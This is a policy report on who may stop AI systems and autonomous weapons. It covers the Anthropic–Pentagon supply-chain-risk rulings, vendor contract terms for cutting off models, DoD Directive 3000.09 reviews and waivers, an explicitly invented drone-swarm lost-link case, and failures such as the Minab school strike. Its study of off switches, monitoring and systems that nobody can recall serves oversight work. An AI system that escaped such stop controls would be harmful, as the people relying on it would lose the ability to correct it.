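Anthropic and the Pentagon have spent most of 2026 in court over how much control a vendor may keep. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

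On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump issued his order to all agencies, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Formal designations followed in early March under section 3252 of the military procurement code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 9 March, Anthropic sued in California over the designation under the first law and in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, over the designation under the second, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department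 of War*.

The Pentagon's case rested mainly on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and accused it of seeking a role in approving operational decisions. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. His other evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did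 not object to that use.

#### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under section 3252. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as referring to covert acts rather than open disagreement about a contract.

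Lin also examined whether Anthropic could stop Claude during an operation. Its usage policy was purely contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing it on the Pentagon's systems. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin was also struck by an email from Michael to Amodei the day after the formal determination, saying "I think we are very close here". She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, and noted that Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

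#### The appeals ruling

MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the government told the D.C. Circuit the California decision did not affect the other designation because the two were distinct actions. The court then ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

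Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", Bot Mutiny reported. The majority also thought that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

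The two rulings can stand together because they apply different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The courts gave different weight to future versions of Claude. Lin observed that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to deploy it, so it can reject one that behaves badly. The D.C. Circuit said that an agency that keeps rejecting new versions will eventually fall behind. Both points seem right. Testing protects an agency from a bad update, but only a second vendor or a model of its own protects it from a vendor whose models become steadily less suitable over two years.

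#### Rehearing and the wider argument

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court appears not to have decided on the petition by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

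The main argument for the Pentagon is that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the military uses lawful tools. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will work, and a company answers to its owners, not to voters. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supports the Pentagon's position. In its statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) complained that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

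Anthropic's side can reply that the developer often knows best where a model fails, and that a use may be lawful only because the law does not yet address it. Anthropic was also open about the restrictions, so the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

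Neither side's position settles who inside the Pentagon may stop a system. A vendor's restriction can rule out a use in advance, but it does not detect faults or shut a system down. An "all lawful uses" term does not assign that authority either. The real-time exception Michael described would be a poor arrangement whichever side is right about the restrictions, because an officer with minutes to act would have to wait for a company to answer a call. If a contract allows exceptions, the parties should agree on them beforehand.

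### Terms to put in the contract

OMB's civilian rules, set out in M-25-21, allow for AI whose code, model and data an agency cannot inspect. The agency must test such AI in other ways, such as by sending it queries and studying the answers. Agencies must also discontinue high-impact AI that does not comply, including purchased systems, so an agency would breach the rules if a contract made it impossible to stop such a system.

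The companion memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), calls for contract terms that let the agency regularly monitor the AI's performance and that require the vendor to give notice before adding new AI features. It also calls for agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor through portable data and models, knowledge transfer and clear pricing. It does not cover AI bought as a component of a national security system. Defence and intelligence agencies can copy its terms, but they will need stronger ones to meet NSPM-11's vendor clause.

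| Contract term | What it lets the accountable official do |
|---|---|
| Notice of each new version 30 days ahead, or at once for an urgent security fix | Test the version before it goes live |
| The right to delay or refuse a new version | Keep a version that works |
| Access to earlier versions for a fixed period | Roll back after a fault |
| Exportable logs of prompts, outputs, versions and settings | Find out what went wrong and which work to redo |
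| A control in the agency's hands that cuts off the model within a stated time | Stop it without the vendor's consent |
| No suspension or new restriction by the vendor without the agency's approval | Rely on the system during an operation |
| Immediate warning of serious faults, including those found by other customers | Act before the fault causes harm |
| Help with shutdown at any hour, and with the move to a replacement | Stop the system safely and keep the work going |
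| The same terms for subcontractors and cloud companies | Stop every part of the service |

The vendor should keep earlier versions for as long as the agency needs to discover a fault. If the vendor deletes the old version after 14 days and the agency checks the model weekly, staff may find a fault on day 7 and still have a week to roll back. A fault that shows up only in a quarterly report would be found long after the old version was deleted. In that case, the vendor would need to keep the old version for at least three months, plus the time it takes to compile the report and restore the model.

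An agency most needs a vendor's help with shutdown when the two are in dispute. Hegseth demanded up to six more months of service from Anthropic in the same statement that announced its designation. A contract should set the length and price of such a transition so that it does not depend on goodwill. It should also reduce fees while a system is suspended, because paying full price for an idle system gives officials another reason to leave it running.

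A small agency may not get all of these terms from a large vendor, but it should not buy a model that it cannot cut off itself. If the agency cannot get access to earlier versions or exportable logs, the accountable official should limit the model to work that the office can do by hand for several weeks, because the agency may have no quick way to reverse a bad update.

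## Assigning authority over autonomous weapons

A weapon may be beyond its operators' control seconds after launch. Much of the power to modify, limit or stop an armed system therefore has to be used before then, by the officials who approve the design and the commander who sets the terms of an attack. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It applies to the whole department, including its intelligence agencies, but not to the CIA.

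### Which weapons the directive covers

Under the directive, a weapon system counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets by itself. Some of these weapons are operator-supervised, meaning they are designed to let an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets and choose when to fire, but it should attack only targets that an operator has selected.

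The operator may select a "specific target group," such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, instead of a single vehicle. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the Pentagon has not clarified how tightly bounded such a group must be. The definition does exclude a general class of targets or a particular model of tank, so an operator who tells a drone to attack any tank of a given model in a valley has left the selection to the drone.

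The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion matters most to intelligence agencies, because software that recommends targets to a human planner is not a weapon system. A faulty recommendation can still lead to deaths, but the directive's reviews do not cover the software that produced it.

### Senior review before development and before fielding

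An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before fielding. For a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, a decision point in Pentagon procurement. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use rather than for testing or exercises. A prototype sent into combat counts as fielded, so a programme cannot avoid the second round of approvals by calling its weapon experimental.

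Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as radio jamming

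The last three exemptions cover only attacks on materiel (equipment), so an autonomous weapon that selects people as its targets always needs the reviews. But equipment can have people inside it, and a supervised air-defence battery would apparently remain exempt even though it could shoot down a crewed aircraft.

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, sit on both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. All three officials on a review must approve, so any one of them can block the weapon.

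| Subject | Before development, the officials verify that | Before fielding, they verify that |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Tests of the weapon, its interface and the training have demonstrated this |
| Limits | The weapon will stay within the intended time and area, or else stop or seek input | A monitoring regime will detect changes in conditions, data and use |
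| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Operators can use the weapon in accordance with the law of war |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | The tests are done, and staff can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Controls | The design minimises failures and their consequences | Trained operators can understand the interface, see the weapon's status and deactivate its functions |
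| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Neither review requires officials to verify who will have authority to deactivate the weapon, or whether that person may do so without permission. A programme could pass both reviews with a clearly marked off switch but without any agreement about who may use it. Programmes can fill this gap by attaching a designation of who holds this authority to the fielding request.

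A modified weapon needs two new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive does not specify how large the difference must be. A working group of representatives from the policy, testing, legal and AI offices, among others, will advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if the service or agency concerned asks. The Pentagon's acquisition guidance must require programmes to document any claim to an exemption. The office that wants the weapon supplies most of the facts, as with risk grades.

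### The waiver for urgent military need

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver from the deputy secretary of defense. A field commander who wants a waiver must persuade one of the four to request it.

The waiver lifts only the senior reviews, so the requirements for testing, legal review, operator training and designs that allow human judgment still apply. The Department of Defense does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards. A waiver granted for a three-week emergency could therefore still be in use two years later. OMB's civilian waivers, by contrast, must be certified every year. A programme that obtains a weapons waiver should give it an expiry date and tell the commander which checks the officials skipped, since the faults those checks would have caught are the most likely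 to turn up in use.

### Powers and duties during use

Anyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of a covered weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise judgment over the use of force, so they must understand what the weapon can and cannot do. The military services must certify that operators have had the training for this.

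Combatant commanders, who run American forces in a region or a field such as special operations, must also limit how autonomous weapons are used. They may use a weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. They must also prevent anyone from using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption, unless the senior officials approve. A commander whose base is under attack may let a supervised gun shoot down incoming drones by itself, but may not reset it to select people approaching the fence as targets without that approval.

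The weapon should also be designed to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it should end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The Pentagon requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will behave this way, but not a guarantee.

The interface must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the weapon will perform. It must also report the weapon's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The technology and data sources must be transparent, auditable and explainable to the relevant staff. Paul Scharre, who annotated the directive for the Washington think tank CNAS in 2023, connected this addition to the spread of deep learning since 2012.

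These rules ensure that a weapon can be stopped, but orders and rules of engagement determine who has the authority to stop it. A unit could let any operator stop an engagement and require the commander's agreement to resume it. That would suit an attack on a parked convoy, where a pause usually does little harm. It would be dangerous aboard a ship that has ten seconds to intercept a missile, so the crew of a defensive weapon needs narrower grounds for stopping it and a second weapon ready to take over.

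### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

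People can exercise the required judgment well before a strike. When a ship's crew turns on an automatic gun, they judge that an attack is likely, that no friendly aircraft are nearby and that the gun is reliable. The gun then selects targets faster than they could. The crew has exercised judgment over the use of force without approving each shot, and an operator can still switch the gun off. If the requirement meant that a person had to approve every strike, no weapon that complied would meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

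Pentagon statements sometimes blur the human role that the directive requires. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not use the phrase "in the loop". Specialists usually use it to mean that a person approves each target, and in that sense the statement is wrong. The statement is defensible if the phrase means that a person takes part somewhere between planning and impact.

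A weapon's engineering also doesn't determine how much judgment a person exercises. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs the senior reviews unless an exemption applies. Authority to change the mode in the field is authority to modify the weapon, and the unit should record who holds it.

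Allied wording is no more exact. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British policy as calling for "meaningful human control" through involvement that suits the context, and NATO's as requiring clear human responsibility. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a more measurable standard. It asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for urgent defence. Inspectors could check compliance with a five-second minimum, but not with a standard such as "appropriate". However, the rule would be satisfied even if the operator had only a blurred image to judge from.

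### The principle that AI must be "governable"

On 21 February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "governable" principle requires engineers to build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is the closest the department has come to a general rule that AI must have an off switch. The principle covers how engineers design AI but does not give anyone the authority to use the switch.

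The 2023 directive repeats all five principles and makes them binding on AI in the weapons it covers, so those weapons must be "governable" for as long as the directive is in force. The status of the 2020 memorandum, which also covers AI outside weapons, is less certain. It predates NSM-25, so the White House probably did not rescind it along with NSM-25 and "associated guidance". However, Secretary Hegseth could withdraw it at any time. An earlier Pentagon order required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), implied that the department would reassess its existing restraints. A programme that wants a lasting basis for an off switch should write the requirement into its own specification.

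### A swarm that loses its data link

Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* defines a swarm as a group of robots that coordinate their actions towards a common goal. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm against a particular tank formation, which breaks up before the drones arrive. The invented case below adds numbers and a lost data link to this scenario.

A commander approves an attack by 30 drones on 12 tanks. One operator watches the drones' video and confirms each tank before the drones attack it. The drones arrive 20 minutes after the brigade spotted the tanks, which have since scattered. The operator has confirmed four of them when the enemy jams the link between the operator and the drones, though the drones can still communicate with one another.

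#### Who can stop it

Nobody can stop the swarm unless the brigade has a second channel that the enemy is not jamming. The operator still has the authority to deactivate the swarm and a button to do it, but the signal will not arrive. Only the limits that people set before launch can now end the attack.

The directive's rule that a weapon must end an engagement or seek further input gives a partial answer. The swarm cannot obtain input without a link, so it must break off if it can no longer keep within the commander's intentions. But losing the link does not by itself require the swarm to break off. If the commander intended the attack to continue without a link, the swarm may carry on.

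| Setting chosen before launch | What the swarm does after losing the link | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Break off | Leaves all 12 tanks | A cheap jammer defeats the attack |
| Finish confirmed targets | Attacks the four confirmed tanks, then breaks off | Nobody can call off the attack if civilians approach |
| Keep searching | Looks for the other eight as well | The drones may choose the wrong vehicles |

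The third setting may also turn the swarm into an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises. If eight scattered tanks no longer make up a particular formation, the drones are selecting targets themselves. No exemption would cover such a weapon, so the brigade commander could not lawfully choose that setting under the directive unless the senior officials had approved the swarm for it or the deputy secretary had waived their review.

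For most attacks, finishing the confirmed targets within a short time limit seems the best of the three options. A commander who expects civilians nearby should choose to break off instead, even though jamming may then save the tanks.

#### What the brigade must decide before launch

The time limit prevents many of the mistaken identifications that an operator would otherwise have to catch. A tank travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can be 3.3 kilometres away after 5 minutes and 13.3 kilometres away after 20, so the area in which it might be grows from about 35 square kilometres to about 560. If there are two other vehicles in each square kilometre and the drones mistake 1% of those they inspect for tanks, a full search of the smaller area would produce about 0.7 mistaken identifications. A full search of the larger area would produce about 11, almost as many as there were tanks.

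Before launch, the commander should therefore have settled and recorded:

- the area the drones may enter and the minute at which they must break off
- how long the link must be down before the lost-link setting takes effect
- which targets, if any, the drones may attack without it
- what they do after breaking off: return, land or disable their warheads
- who may send a stop order, and over which second channel

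The second item needs testing under realistic jamming. If the link often drops for three seconds, a swarm that breaks off after two seconds without it will rarely finish an attack. If the swarm waits five minutes, it may hit everything it has found before the setting takes effect.

#### Who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose one of the drones destroys a farm lorry. The Pentagon official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use, not the software. That is right about the software, but it leaves many people who could be responsible. Similarly, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would bear command responsibility for an unlawful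 strike after the formation had scattered.

The most useful way to divide accountability is by the decision that caused the error.

| Cause of the strike | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The search area or time limit was too generous | The commander who set it |
| The operator confirmed the lorry as a tank before the link failed | The operator, or the service if its display or training was misleading |
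| A software fault took the drones outside the approved area | The officials who approved fielding and the service that tested the swarm |
| Somebody switched on "keep searching" without approval | That person, and any commander who allowed it |

The commander remains accountable for the attack as a whole in every row, because they chose to launch a weapon that nobody can recall. But if the inquiry examines only the commander's decision, the software fault will still be there on the next mission. The brigade needs evidence to tell the four causes apart, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own log. The brigade should therefore store the settings and orders on the ground before launch, and each drone should send its latest images to another drone before attacking.

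### The overdue revision of the directive

In NSPM-11, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September 2026 and to review it every year after that. The update must account for AI's changing capabilities and ensure that the Pentagon adopts systems that respect the chain of command. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle.

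The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline. It may have issued one privately, although it cleared the 2023 version for public release. The 2023 text therefore remains the latest that a programme can cite. When a new text appears, the first provisions to compare with the 2023 version are the list of approving officials, the waiver, the rule about stopping or seeking input, and the "governable" principle.

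Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the revision a week after the president ordered it. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) credited the 2023 directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits and "allow for termination". He warned that weakening its reviews could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries. The United States might then lose its bases or overflight rights there, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. He asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has staff dedicated to the issue of civilian harm, and wanted answers by 26 June.

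He had received no reply when NOTUS published its article the following week. In its statement to NOTUS, the Pentagon gave an assurance about a human in the loop but did not address friendly fire, allied bases or enemy manipulation.

#### The new targeting doctrine

Later in June, news emerged of a new Pentagon targeting doctrine that may affect more strikes than the directive does. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which cites internal documents seen by Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon approved the doctrine in April and that it opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a commentary on the same news by the software company SoftwareSeni, concludes that commanders would move from approving each strike to supervising AI recommendations, with a veto they might have only seconds to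 use. The Pentagon has not released the text, so this second-hand reading should be treated with caution. If it is correct, the person with the veto needs to know in advance which strikes will go ahead unless they use it.

#### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

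The new command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems, and Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". Under the 2023 directive, the services design, test and submit weapons for review, while combatant commanders use them within the terms of their approval. The new command could end up doing both, as Special Operations Command already does. A command that uses its own weapons will hear about their faults quickly, but the commander responsible for producing drones in quantity would also decide whether to ground them. Someone outside the command, such as the Pentagon's director of operational testing, should also have the authority to suspend a faulty model.

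### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress may put some of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), in June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft gives content to "appropriate levels of human judgment" by requiring that covered systems:

- allow human operators to supervise them
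- include methods for intervention or termination
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of target selection data and logic
- operate in compliance with the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

The draft would also write the senior review process into law, create a repository for failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. At the same time, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The committee's Republican majority accepted the provisions, which largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

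The second and third requirements come close to a stop requirement, and they would be harder to withdraw than a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite alone. But they don't specify who may intervene, and they would not have saved the operator in the swarm case unless "fail-safe" includes a rule for what happens when manual control is impossible. Lawmakers could close these gaps by requiring each unit to name the person who may terminate an engagement, and by requiring a lost-link setting that determines what the weapon does when it loses contact with its operator.

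The House Armed Services Committee's version would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that recommends targets or plans attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". In the war with Iran this year, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had listed as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. If so, even a perfect review of the missile would not have prevented the strike. CSIS goes further than the committee and argues for treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right.

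The full House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the House and Senate versions, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). One section sets standards for networked autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. The committee did not say in its announcement whether the text kept the Senate's rules on intervention and termination or the House's rules on targeting software. Neither set of rules binds the Pentagon unless it is in the final bill that Congress passes and the president signs.

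### Faster approval

One argument for faster review is that delays can also cost lives. The White House argues that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors fielded autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that new technology can make a policy outdated within six months. In November, Hegseth issued a memo to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the memo as an attempt to reform historically slow processes.

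Software updates make the problem worse. If an enemy changes its jamming every two weeks and each substantial update needs three months of review, the software on drones in the field will be about six changes behind. Troops may then use an unapproved version or do without the drones, and neither is safer than a quick review.

The opposing case is that an autonomous weapon can repeat one mistake many times before anybody notices. Gallego's worry about manipulation is strongest here, because an enemy can look for faults that testers miss. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon also proposes to cut the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds, so reviewers may have less evidence as well as less time. In *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch sees the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's restrictions as a sign that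 the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. More human approvals at the moment of firing may not make up for a weaker review. Witnesses told Congress in September that approval alone may not ensure human control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he is not very concerned about an update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

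It is hard to judge how much the senior reviews delay weapons. No published figures appear to show how long the reviews take, and DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon refuses to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Many of the most urgent weapons do not need senior review. For example, a supervised gun that protects a base from drones is already exempt, so any delay comes from another part of the approval process.

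That weakens the argument for removing checks, but leaves a good argument for doing them faster. The approving officials could set themselves a 30-day deadline, after which the deputy secretary decides. They could also state in each approval which later changes it covers, such as new jamming frequencies within a tested range, so that routine updates need no new review. If a weapon is fielded with less testing, the approval should at first confine it to places and ranges where an operator can reliably reach it. The officials can lift that limit once the weapon has a record of working, including stopping when ordered to.

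## Why officials with the authority fail to use it

An official with a signed designation and a working off switch may still leave a faulty system running. Inquiries and experiments point to five causes, which often occur together but need different remedies. A longer deadline, for example, will not help an official who fears for their job.

| Cause | What an observer would see | Most promising remedy |
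|---|---|---|
| Does not notice | Outsiders or accidents reveal faults before the office does | Tell staff what the system does not check, and who does |
| Lacks time | Staff approve outputs faster than they could read the evidence | Narrow the system's criteria and cut caseloads beforehand |
| Defers to the machine | Staff accept wrong outputs that they could have checked | Train staff on the system's errors and make correcting it easy |
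| Doubts the authority | Staff ask one another who may decide, and legal advice stays in draft | Suspend the doubtful use and set a deadline for an answer |
| Expects punishment | Staff voice worries in private but rarely pause anything | Protect people who pause a system in good faith |

Experiments give some support to the remedies for deference. The others rest mainly on what inquiries and reporters found after something had gone wrong.

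### The official does not notice

An American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published them by late October.

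The strike and the heavy loss of life are well established, but AI's role is not. The fullest account comes from officials who described the unpublished review to American reporters. A Chinese summary of that reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), says American intelligence had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

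Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. Maven is a battlefield intelligence platform made by Palantir. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

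Researchers call it an error of omission when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and an error of commission when a person acts on the machine's wrong advice. Minab may have involved both, since Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by September. Erfan (2026) adds in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that President Trump initially blamed Iran and that investigators also cited staffing cuts, though the newsletter is openly hostile to the administration. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, a person who approves a target based on an old image has not corrected the error.

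The evidence from earlier uses of Maven is also disputed. During the 2019 American raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in Syria, Maven's software reportedly detected a vehicle carrying a farm worker and two friends. A ground commander then called in an attack in which the friends were killed and the worker lost his right arm. The US military rejected the worker's claim and never released the results of a second review, according to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*. The detection came before the attack, but this does not show that the commander relied on it.

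*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that introducing Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. American strikes and civilian deaths there rose after its introduction, which undermines any claim that the system had already proved safer for civilians. Changes in American policy also contributed, so the rise does not show that Maven caused the deaths.

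The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. For a targeting tool, the designation could state that the software does not check the age of its images, and name the person who does. This remedy fits reporters' accounts of Minab, but it has little experimental support, because most of the experiments discussed below tested errors of commission, in which people follow a system's wrong advice.

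### The official lacks time

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Two official inquiries examined what happened when Patriot crews had to decide quickly. According to MIT Technology Review, the system's computers classify the objects that its radar detects and show the results to the crew as icons.

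The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming directly at them. They sent a coded request for identification and got no reply. The Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

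The British board of inquiry traced the shooting to several earlier decisions and failures:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq.
- The Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to identify false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace.
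- The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used.

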